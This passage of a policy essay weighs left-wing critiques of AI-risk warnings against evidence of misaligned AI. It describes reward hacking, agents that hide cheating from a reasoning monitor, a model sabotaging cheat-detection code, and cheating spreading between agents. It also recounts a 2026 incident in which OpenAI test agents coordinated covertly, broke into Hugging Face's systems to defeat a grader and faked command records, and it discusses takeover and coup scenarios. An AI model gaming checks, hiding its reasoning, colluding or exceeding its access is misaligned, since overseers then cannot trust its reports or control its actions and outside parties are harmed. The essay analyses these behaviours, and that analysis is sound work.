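Companies can also benefit when people dismiss warnings about extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two researchers now alarmed about AI, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. If we dismissed every claim that suits a company, we would also have to dismiss the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction, because it suited Meta.

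*Current Affairs*, another left-wing magazine, takes the companies at their word in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. It argues that executives are gambling with other people's lives if they believe their warnings and deceiving the public if they don't, so either way they are poorly suited to oversee the technology. The argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

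The companies' best answer is that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would carry on. This could be true, and it is the reasoning behind *Pacing the Frontier*. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, so the argument can't show that any particular company is careful. The argument also supports binding rules, since voluntary promises don't stop careless developers. An executive who uses it and then lobbies against binding rules gives us good reason to doubt him.

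Hagen Blix, also writing from the left, thinks critics spend too much effort exposing exaggeration. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix argues that AI is a series of political projects, and that ending the hype would solve hardly any problems.

### What a motive can show

A warning is weaker evidence when the person or company giving it has a motive to do so even if the threat isn't real. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI seriously threatens humanity. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn you 90% of the time if the threat were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, her warning should raise your estimate to 50%. A company that profits from warnings might give one 90% of the time if the threat were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%.

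The company's motive makes its warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 10%. If you had mistaken the company for a disinterested scientist and raised your estimate to 50%, learning about its motive should bring you back down to 11%, not to zero. So the socialist writer Richard Seymour, whom Phillips quotes as calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit", needs another argument. Whether AI could escape control depends on how the systems behave. Gebru and Ringer can dispute that on technical grounds, but they can't settle it by looking at who profits.

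A company's motive is a much better guide to who should make decisions than to whether its warnings are true. A company that stands to gain from safety rules shouldn't write them alone or choose its own auditor, whether or not its warnings are true. This matters more if they are true, because justified fear may lead people to give a few companies exclusive control of the most powerful AI.

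## Does the analysis address AI systems that pursue the wrong goals?

Whether an AI system could escape its owners' control depends largely on what it learned to pursue in training. A system can pursue a goal its developers didn't intend without being conscious, angry or ambitious. This usually happens because developers reward what they can measure, which isn't quite what they want.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

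Late in training, a developer gives a model a very large number of tasks, and a person or program scores each result. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Olson (2026), in *AI's original sin is written into its training*, blames this method for recent cases of models lying to people.

Someone who wants a model to write working software may reward it for any code that passes a set of tests. The model can earn that reward by writing good code, or by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking.

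A simple model shows when it pays. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h* and earns one point, while a failed attempt earns nothing. A cheat also earns one point, unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d* and costs *k* points. Cheating earns more on average when

(1 − *d*) − *dk* > *h*, which is the same as *d* < (1 − *h*)/(1 + *k*)

With a penalty of one point, the grader must catch 5% of cheats for honest work to score as well as cheating on a task where honest work succeeds 90% of the time. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time, the grader must catch 35%, and if the task is impossible, 50%. Graders therefore have to get better at catching cheats as tasks get harder.

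Penalties can also lead training to favour cheats that are hard to detect, because *d* is zero for a cheat that the grader never detects. Baker and colleagues (2025) found this effect at OpenAI, where a second model could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading an agent's written reasoning. When the researchers made the second model's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

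Habits a model learns in training can also spread to unrelated tasks. In August 2025 Quanta Magazine described experiments by Owain Evans and others on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, they trained it on examples in which people chose a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The model became more willing to take risks and described itself as "bold". In a later one, they trained it to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

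MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar with reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage cheat-detection code in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. What a model learns from cheating seems to depend on whether the cheating broke a rule.

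AI systems also misbehave outside the laboratory. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied 180,000 transcripts of people using AI between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, about four in every thousand, in which the AI went against the user's intentions or acted deceptively. The true rate is unknown, because the transcripts may not be typical and successful deception might leave no trace in them.

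### Can agents learn to cheat from one another?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School tested whether cheating can spread between agents without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the hypotheses in advance. Each agent had to write code for a problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. Agents could pass the test only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

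In the team experiments, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
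| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the first one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record on the first one | 32% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nobody marked any work as accepted. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

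Two explanations are plausible, and both probably apply. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection.

The experiments are weaker evidence that the habit lasts. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again within the same conversation, but when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents with no exposure. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

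Political economists might recognise the result, because people also cut corners when managers pay for results and overlook the methods. But the incentive doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats under the same instructions and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Something in how Anthropic trained it must have made the difference. This doesn't mean Anthropic has solved the problem, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

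### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI faced a similar choice with far more at stake. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by three investigators who spent six days at the company.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

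The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and fail them for it, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader. On 11 July this led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents helped break into its systems, mainly to learn how the grader worked, and they reached private databases and code. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

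They were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test didn't cover how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have submitted the calculated answer and passed.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes METR found were small tests.

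This evidence has weaknesses. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis and admits that its wish to keep companies cooperative affected some drafting decisions. The counts are therefore approximate, but the central facts are firmer because Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion and METR could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them.

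### Are these systems too weak to be dangerous?

Emily Bender, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. They think people who fear superintelligent machines and people who promise them believe the same hype, and that the danger comes from people who trust bad software. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) similarly argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged the use of unready AI in war and health care.

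These critics are right that weak software can do great harm, and a hospital can injure patients with a system that has no goals. But the claim that models can't do much now looks wrong. About 30 hours after one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, another was running its own programs on the company's servers. Agents divided the work among themselves, and some invented a system of digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report of another case at OpenAI, in which an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around the company's constraints.

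A system can also escape control without understanding anything. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted the word "rogue" in some sense. He pointed out that programs have always been able to damage files before anyone could stop them, and that some old computer viruses probably still circulate.

The July agents were also often foolish. They spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist, made confident predictions that turned out wrong, and crashed several of their own runs. Bender and Hanna could fairly cite this as evidence that the agents lacked understanding. But it is not reassuring, because the same agents had access to another company's servers.

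### Was it ordinary negligence?

Scientists at AI Now give a stronger response, which doesn't depend on AI being weak. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says OpenAI trained agents to attack computer systems, gave them the tools, put them in an insecure environment and didn't monitor them. A researcher who let a home-made computer worm escape in this way would be in serious trouble. Like Ringer, she thinks talk of what the agents wanted lets the company avoid responsibility.

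Her colleague Boyan Milanov told *The New York Times* in October that companies are responsible for failing to follow standard security procedures, according to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. In *WIRED* in November, Khlaaf contrasted unsupported claims about extinction with the established field of risk assessment. Engineers outside AI Now agree with much of this. Lili Su, a computer engineer interviewed in Poltorak's *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave*, blames training gaps and configuration errors, not malice. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, notes that OpenAI reportedly left the system running unchecked for days.

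METR's timeline is good evidence for Khlaaf's view. Agents had gained administrator access to the software store by 26 June. On 4 July their activity caused a breakdown, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July and approved new tests the next day. It later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A company with that much warning should have watched the new tests closely.

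Khlaaf overstates her case in places. She says OpenAI set an impossible task "just to see what happens", but METR found that nobody had intended the tasks to be impossible. She also says METR speculated from too little evidence because it lacked system logs. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, as well as the contents of the main message board.

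The negligence argument implies that AI companies should be subject to the rules that already govern dangerous engineering and should pay for the damage they cause. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, considers whether lawsuits over hacking by their agents could ruin AI companies. Liability works well in cases like this, where the victim is known and the company can pay, but it works badly for the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it has.

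Khlaaf's account fits this case better than the rival view that careful engineers would have had such accidents too, because OpenAI had skipped precautions that were available. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the rival view. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" in 1984 for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce whatever precautions people take.

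Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear power plants, compares AI to a reactor, which can run out of control without being intelligent. The comparison shows that a disaster doesn't require intent. But it breaks down because some agents in July altered the records of their own commands, whereas a reactor doesn't alter its gauges to get a better inspection report. Safety engineers usually assume that a failing machine isn't working against the people who monitor it. Computer security experts plan for opponents, including dishonest employees, so Khlaaf's own field has suitable methods. To use them, though, she would have to treat the model as a possible opponent, which is hard to do while insisting that it merely does what its makers built it to do.

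### What do competition and weak safeguards leave unexplained?

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist interviewed for NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. He also says competition gives each company little reason to add safety controls on its own. Political economists are good at explaining these company incentives.

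| What happened in July | What competition and weak safeguards explain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found one another | Nearly all of it, since they shared a software store that didn't keep its users apart | Why they looked for ways to cheat |
| OpenAI resumed testing soon after a security failure | Probably much of it, though nobody has shown how far commercial pressure hurried the decision | Little |
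| More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack | Why they were able to | Why they did it after noting that it was outside their task |
| No agent alerted a person | Part of it, since they had no obvious way to report a problem | Why hardly any considered it |
| Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

METR's software sorted the written reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 finding solutions, and 21 helping the others. These numbers are only suggestive, because models don't always write down their real reasons. Most of the reasons fit Cappos's explanation, but the agents that wrecked their own runs to benefit the group don't, because they were no longer pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them.

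Vaid's experiments suggest that the attack spread so quickly because agents often break a rule after seeing others break it. Agents in those experiments also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, and in July many agents could see that honest methods weren't working. Khlaaf adds that OpenAI trains agents to cooperate, and suspects that they learned their style from old hackers' message boards. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases.

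All these explanations involve training, which METR had agreed not to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Khlaaf also wants investigators to examine the training data and rewards. METR and Khlaaf disagree about whether to describe agents as having intentions, but they would ask OpenAI for much the same documents.

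OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Millar (2026) notes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Google announced its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May without knowing it. Similar failures at rival companies could mean that they are all careless or that they all train models in similar ways. Counting incidents can't show which explanation is right, because the companies are in the same race and use much the same methods.

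The incident's significance is also disputed. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She also said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf rejects that claim, and no one can measure the distance. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not lasting control, and Hugging Face stopped the last of them by cancelling their access. But a takeover would require large numbers of agents to coordinate without permission, and these agents coordinated that way for days.

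### Is the corporation the misaligned machine?

In a 2017 essay for *BuzzFeed News*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that companies already behave like this, pursuing growth or profit regardless of the harm to everyone else. He thought technology executives feared such a machine because it resembled their own businesses.

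Companies do game their measures. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Sales were supposed to show that customers wanted the bank's services, much as a passed test is supposed to show that code works. The analogy also fits Marx's view that competition forces capitalists to keep accumulating whether or not they want to. A chief executive who fears AI but builds it because rivals will is in roughly this position.

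Chiang's comparison between companies and AI systems fits conflict between owners and the public better than it fits owners losing control of their systems. A company that pollutes a river to save money is usually doing what its shareholders want, at the expense of people downstream, whereas a misaligned AI system fails its owners too.

Companies also act through people. Wells Fargo's employees could refuse to open fake accounts, and some reported the practice. A court can fine a company, seize its property or order it to close, but it can't fine a model, and closing the model's developer may not help if copies are running on undiscovered computers. In July, hundreds of agents turned to a new target within hours, and few companies could redirect their staff so quickly.

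Economists have studied a closer parallel, a principal–agent problem in which managers pursue their own interests instead of the shareholders'. Shareholders respond with audits, independent directors and pay linked to the share price, and some managers respond by manipulating the share price. This history is relevant to misaligned AI because it shows that rewards tied to a measure invite people to game it. But shareholders can dismiss bad managers and usually understand their motives, such as money, status or an easier life. Nobody yet understands a model's goals that well.

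### Owners' power depends on obedience

Political economists who study AI usually assume that it does what its owners want. This is why ownership matters so much in their accounts, since a company with the best models can replace workers, influence voters or run a government's services. Khlaaf states this assumption simply when she says of AI systems, "We control them and we build them." She accepts that a badly built system can run out of control, but she sees this as a failure by its builders, not as something that might happen even to careful ones. Most accounts of AI-enabled coups also assume that AI is obedient, since the plotters need it to carry out their orders.

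Owning an AI system is worth much less if the system doesn't obey its owner. A company's legal title to a data centre works because courts, police and employees respect it. The title has no effect on a system that ignores its owner's instructions, and a group that had replaced the employees and police with that system would have nobody left to enforce the title.

Because copies of one model tend to act alike, rulers who relied on them would also find disobedience harder to survive. If 1,000 human officials each had an independent 5% chance of disobeying at a critical moment, about 50 would disobey and the others could cover for them. If copies of one model with the same 5% chance replaced those officials, there would be about a 5% chance that all the copies disobeyed at once, and the rulers would already have dismissed the people who might have helped.

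Something like this has happened with human soldiers. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as troops, partly because men without local families seemed more loyal. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took power, which they held for more than 250 years.

Political economists reasonably reply that owners don't want to be overthrown and won't give power to machines they can't trust. This will prevent some mistakes, but owners can respond only to faults they can see, and training can teach a model to hide its faults. An owner who fears a rival may also accept a risk he would otherwise refuse. OpenAI had good reason to avoid a public scandal in July, yet it gave agents that had already broken its rules another opportunity.

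Nor would disobedience protect the public from the owners. The agents defied OpenAI, and the victim was another company.

### Suppose a public body had trained the same model

To test how much of the danger comes from private ownership, we can imagine that a public laboratory, with no competitors and no need for profit, trains the model from the July incident in exactly the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four ways an AI disaster can begin, and public ownership would affect each differently.

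| How a disaster begins | With a public owner, no race and the same training |
|---|---|
| Competitive deployment, in which rivals release systems too early | Mostly removed, unless another country is racing |
| Organisational failure, such as poor monitoring | Less likely, because staff would have more time, but still possible |
| Harmful human use | Still possible, but officials would control the system instead of executives |
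| Misalignment | Unchanged, because the same rewards would teach the same habits |

Khlaaf's example of Chernobyl supports the second row because it shows that a public body can be careless, secretive and behind schedule without a competitor. The Soviet state, which had no commercial rival, owned the reactor that exploded there in 1986. Operators had switched off safety systems to carry out a test, and officials hadn't told them about a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design.

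Some evidence also comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI. METR mentions that agents from other companies have improvised message boards, and links to an incident report by the institute. According to a version of Olson's column in Jewish World Review, an institute's incident report found that deception had "emerged as a by-product" of an agent's attempt to complete a hard task. In a separate study in July, the institute said that every new model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. This shows that a public setting doesn't stop the behaviour, but companies had made the models, so the tests don't show that public training would produce it.

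The thought experiment unfairly assumes that the public laboratory would use the same training. Political economists can argue that companies train as they do because they are in a race. Automatic graders are cheap and fast, but a laboratory under less pressure could pay people to check more work, remove impossible tasks and wait until it understood a fault before building a larger model. In the earlier formula, this could raise *d*, the chance of catching a cheat. If they are right, public ownership would reduce misalignment as well as carelessness.

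This is probably true to some extent, but time helps only if the laboratory knows how to use it. Checking more work raises *d* for the cheats people can recognise but leaves it at zero for the rest. People will recognise fewer cheats as models take on work that few people understand. Competition also doesn't always produce the worst behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's tests, came from one of the competing companies.

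Researchers could test this by varying the training and the pressure separately. They could train copies of a small model with either hurried or careful grading, run Vaid's tests on them, and compare how often they cheat. If careful grading removed nearly all the cheating, and the difference held for larger models, ownership and competition would explain most of the problem. If much of the cheating remained, changing the owner would leave a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

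## Would the proposed remedies reduce both dangers?

Only a few of the proposed remedies clearly reduce both dangers, and some reduce one while increasing the other. Taking power away from companies wouldn't by itself make AI safe, because a public laboratory that trained its models the way OpenAI does could lose control of them just as OpenAI did. Solving misalignment wouldn't spread power either, because the developer would then own AI workers that never refused an order, which is what a coup plotter wants most.

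### Break-ups, a commons and open weights

A court could order Google, Amazon or Microsoft to separate its cloud business from its stakes in AI developers. The cloud company would then have less reason to deny computing power to a rival, and less money for lobbying. But a break-up doesn't change how anyone trains a model, and more competitors could speed up the race to develop AI. It might still limit the damage from a hidden fault. If officials divided their work evenly among five unrelated models instead of using copies of one, a fault in one model would affect only a fifth of that work, unless training had produced the same fault in the others.

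Verdegem thinks break-ups may be counter-productive, because a social network is useful partly because everybody is on it. That hardly applies to chatbots, whose users gain little from one another. He would prefer a commons that includes a shared pool of data, which citizens could add to and use with few or no intellectual property restrictions. Data trusts could manage the pool as intermediaries between the people who produce data and the organisations that want it. Patients could, for example, hand control of their scans to a trust that let a university train a cancer detector but refused an insurer. Governments would also pay for computers that universities, public bodies and small firms could use, and for salaries that keep experts in public service. Verdegem rejects the claim that public investment stifles innovation, arguing that governments funded the technology behind GPS, touch screens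 and Google's search algorithm.

A commons would weaken the companies' hold on the resources needed to build AI. Whether it would prevent a coup depends on who can give the AI systems orders, since a million people could jointly own a data centre while one administrator held the passwords. Verdegem wants democratic oversight and suggests cooperatives that workers and users manage together. A commons would also need a rule that nobody can use its most powerful models alone and unobserved.

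Public compute could do more to reduce misalignment than common ownership itself. With it, outside researchers could rerun parts of a company's training to find out which rewards teach a model to cheat. Few of them can afford to do this now.

In June 2026, Sanders proposed sharing the gains more directly, through a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept the shares, the government would benefit when those companies did, so it might regulate them less strictly.

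Open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed models, limit what a monopolist can charge, and anyone can examine them for faults. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain a model to obey requests it used to refuse.

### Workers, courts and auditors

The AI Now Institute wants workers to organise partly to keep public institutions out of the control of people who use AI to hollow them out. Its first example is a campaign with federal employees' unions against DOGE. Keeping officials in their jobs would make a coup harder, because they could refuse unlawful orders. It would also make misaligned AI less dangerous, because an official who still does part of the job can notice when a system stops following instructions and take over if somebody switches it off.

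Unions mostly have goals other than safer staffing. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes a convention in June at which labour leaders attacked "bossware" (software that monitors employees), data harvesting and discriminatory algorithms. Safer staffing would be a side effect of winning on those issues, and employers will resist it if AI becomes much cheaper than people.

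Liability gives courts some power over what companies do and makes carelessness expensive, up to the limit of what a company can pay. It has little effect on someone plotting to seize power who expects to control the courts. Insurance against lawsuits would also raise the fixed cost of building a model, which is harder for small developers to afford.

Outside audits address both dangers more directly. An auditor looking for hidden goals doesn't need to know whether a chief executive planted a secret loyalty in a model or badly chosen rewards taught it to deceive its graders, and many of the same tests could reveal either. But the auditor has to be independent. Companies hire their own auditors under the White House Accord, and an executive who had planted a loyalty would be unlikely to hire a strict one.

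### Collective bargaining over data

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that people who produce information should bargain as a group with the organisations that build AI from it. They start from the old economic problem of how producers of information can recover their costs. An investigative article may cost a newspaper thousands of pounds to produce and almost nothing to copy. In the earlier formula, *F* is large and *c* is close to zero, so if competition pushes the price down to *c*, the newspaper never earns back *F*.

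Societies have worked around this problem with copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies. The difficulty of extracting useful information from a mass of documents also helped. AI removes much of that difficulty, even where copyright still protects the wording. Once everyone has software that can interpret everything public, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to act on it. If a chemist publishes a way to make a better battery, thousands of people can now understand it, but the profit goes to the company that can build a factory first.

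Vincent and colleagues fear that investors would then do best by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", very few actors, or even one, would hold nearly all financial, informational and market power. That could well be a catastrophic concentration of power, and it would not require a coup.

They want trusted organisations to bargain on behalf of large groups. Journalists, researchers and artists are the main examples, but online communities, religious groups and unions could also take part. The organisations would negotiate with AI companies and some state bodies over permitted uses, reporting and payment. A guild of medical illustrators, for example, might let a developer train a teaching tool on its members' drawings, forbid their use in advertising, require a yearly report and take a share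 of the revenue.

An invented example shows why newspapers should bargain together. Suppose a model trained on the archives of 1,000 local newspapers is worth $50 million more than one trained on none of them, but leaving out any single archive lowers its value by only $1,000. Newspapers that negotiate separately can expect at most $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. If they refuse as a group, the developer stands to lose the full $50 million.

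Such a group might break antitrust law, since competitors who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to create a "safe harbour", a promise that such joint bargaining doesn't violate the law. The groups would also need tools to trace where data came from and estimate how much it improved a model, and they would have to stop companies from taking the data without asking.

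The authors give several reasons for thinking that all this would make a catastrophe less likely:

- An actor that wanted to dominate the economy would have to set aside safety and accountability to win, so the winner would tend to be among the least careful. This applies whether the winner is a person or an AI system. Slowing the concentration of capital would make such a victory less likely.
- Governments and researchers need information that a model has never seen in order to test it properly. If a few companies owned all the valuable information, nobody else could set a fair test.
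- Developers with better data would depend less on ever more compute, would know more about what went into their models and could predict harm more easily.
- Groups that hold information could release it cautiously, and they care about more than profit.

The argument about who wins is unusual because it covers both human rulers and misaligned AI. The argument about testing also has some support, since the gap between open and closed models looks larger on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers train on the public questions.

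But this proposal is untested, and it may provide little leverage. Companies already have most of the old text, and models now generate much of their own training material. A strike by journalists, like one by annotators, would affect only future models. Licence fees could also favour the largest companies, which can spread them over more users. Vincent and colleagues suggest that groups could share data freely with everyone except market leaders, which would solve that problem if it could be enforced. They also acknowledge that organised labour could become a harmful cartel.

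They doubt that regulation from above can work, because AI companies have too much political influence and governments struggle to coordinate. Yet their own plan depends on regulators granting the safe harbour, which the same companies could oppose. Bargaining over articles and drawings also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem there was how OpenAI trained and supervised its agents. The groups would have to demand a say in training and supervision too.

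### Stopping construction, or banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026. In the press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, while Sanders objects to billionaires deciding the future of humanity. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. Gizmodo reports that these include government approval of AI systems before release, no increase in electricity prices, protection against job losses and a share of the gains for the public. The draft bill from Sanders' office also includes warnings from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, so it combines local complaints with fears of catastrophe.

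A moratorium would slow the training of larger models and give researchers time to study existing ones. It could also entrench today's leading companies. Companies that already own data centres would keep them, newcomers couldn't build any, and rents would rise as demand grew. Construction could also move abroad, which is why the bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. Building trade unions oppose the moratorium because their members want the construction jobs.

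Local activists have brought about pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile, according to the AI Now Institute. When a town refuses a data centre, the company usually builds it in another town, so the refusal does little to reduce the danger of misalignment. But the residents have used a check on corporate power that doesn't depend on a sympathetic national government.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet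 department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting and get approval before releasing a model. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

If it worked, the ban would be the strongest measure here against misalignment, because the systems people might lose control of would not be built. It would do less to prevent a coup. The ban would probably cover the AI in Forethought's scenarios, which is better than the best human experts at military skills, but a few battalions of obedient robots with no other skills might be enough to take a capital.

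The bill's definitions are also broad. It would outlaw any system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive people or automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen concludes that the bill would therefore ban current frontier models, and points out that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Supporters could answer that they want to stop models with such abilities. But Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, so Congress would need to define what it bans more carefully. In November he suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, but the current bill mentions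 that term only once and doesn't define it.

| Remedy | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust and break-ups | Reduces it in the market; does little about a government | Little direct effect; may speed up the race |
| Public compute and a data commons | Reduces dependence on companies, but could strengthen whoever runs the public system | Helps outsiders study training |
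| Open weights | Weakens monopolies | Easier to study, impossible to recall |
| Collective bargaining over data | Slows concentration if groups can really withhold data | Mostly indirect, through private tests and reporting |
| Worker organising | Keeps people who can refuse orders | Keeps people who can notice faults and take over |
| Liability | Keeps courts involved while they are independent | Encourages care, up to what a company can pay |
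| Independent audits | Can reveal secret loyalties | Can reveal hidden goals that training produced |
| Data-centre moratoria | Give residents a veto, but may protect existing owners | Buy time if construction doesn't move elsewhere |
| Ban on superintelligence | Removes the most powerful tool, but gives a new department great power | Strong if countries can enforce it |

### Does spreading AI make a race harder to stop?

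Political economists want more people to have access to powerful AI, while safety researchers often want fewer, because each additional developer could have an accident or sell to a criminal. If each developer independently had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% with five developers and 39% with 50.

More developers also make it harder to agree on a slower pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare.

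In an invented example, a company gains 10 if every company slows down and 6 if it races, whatever the others do. If it slows down and a rival races, it gains nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the company thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will slow down too. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that they all do is 66% with four rivals and 59% with five, so adding a fifth rival is enough to restart the race. If inspections raised each rival's chance to 97%, slowing down would still be the better choice with 16 rivals.

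People who want to spread AI widely can reply that defenders also benefit. A hospital with a good open model can look for weaknesses in its own software before a criminal does. Outsiders can also examine more models, and one model's failure affects fewer people. This reply is strongest for ordinary uses and for hacking, where a company can often fix a flaw once it knows about it. It is weak for biological weapons, because protecting a population takes longer than fixing software. One compromise is to release models openly after a delay, once researchers have tested them for dangerous abilities, so that everyone gets useful AI but fewer people have the newest models.

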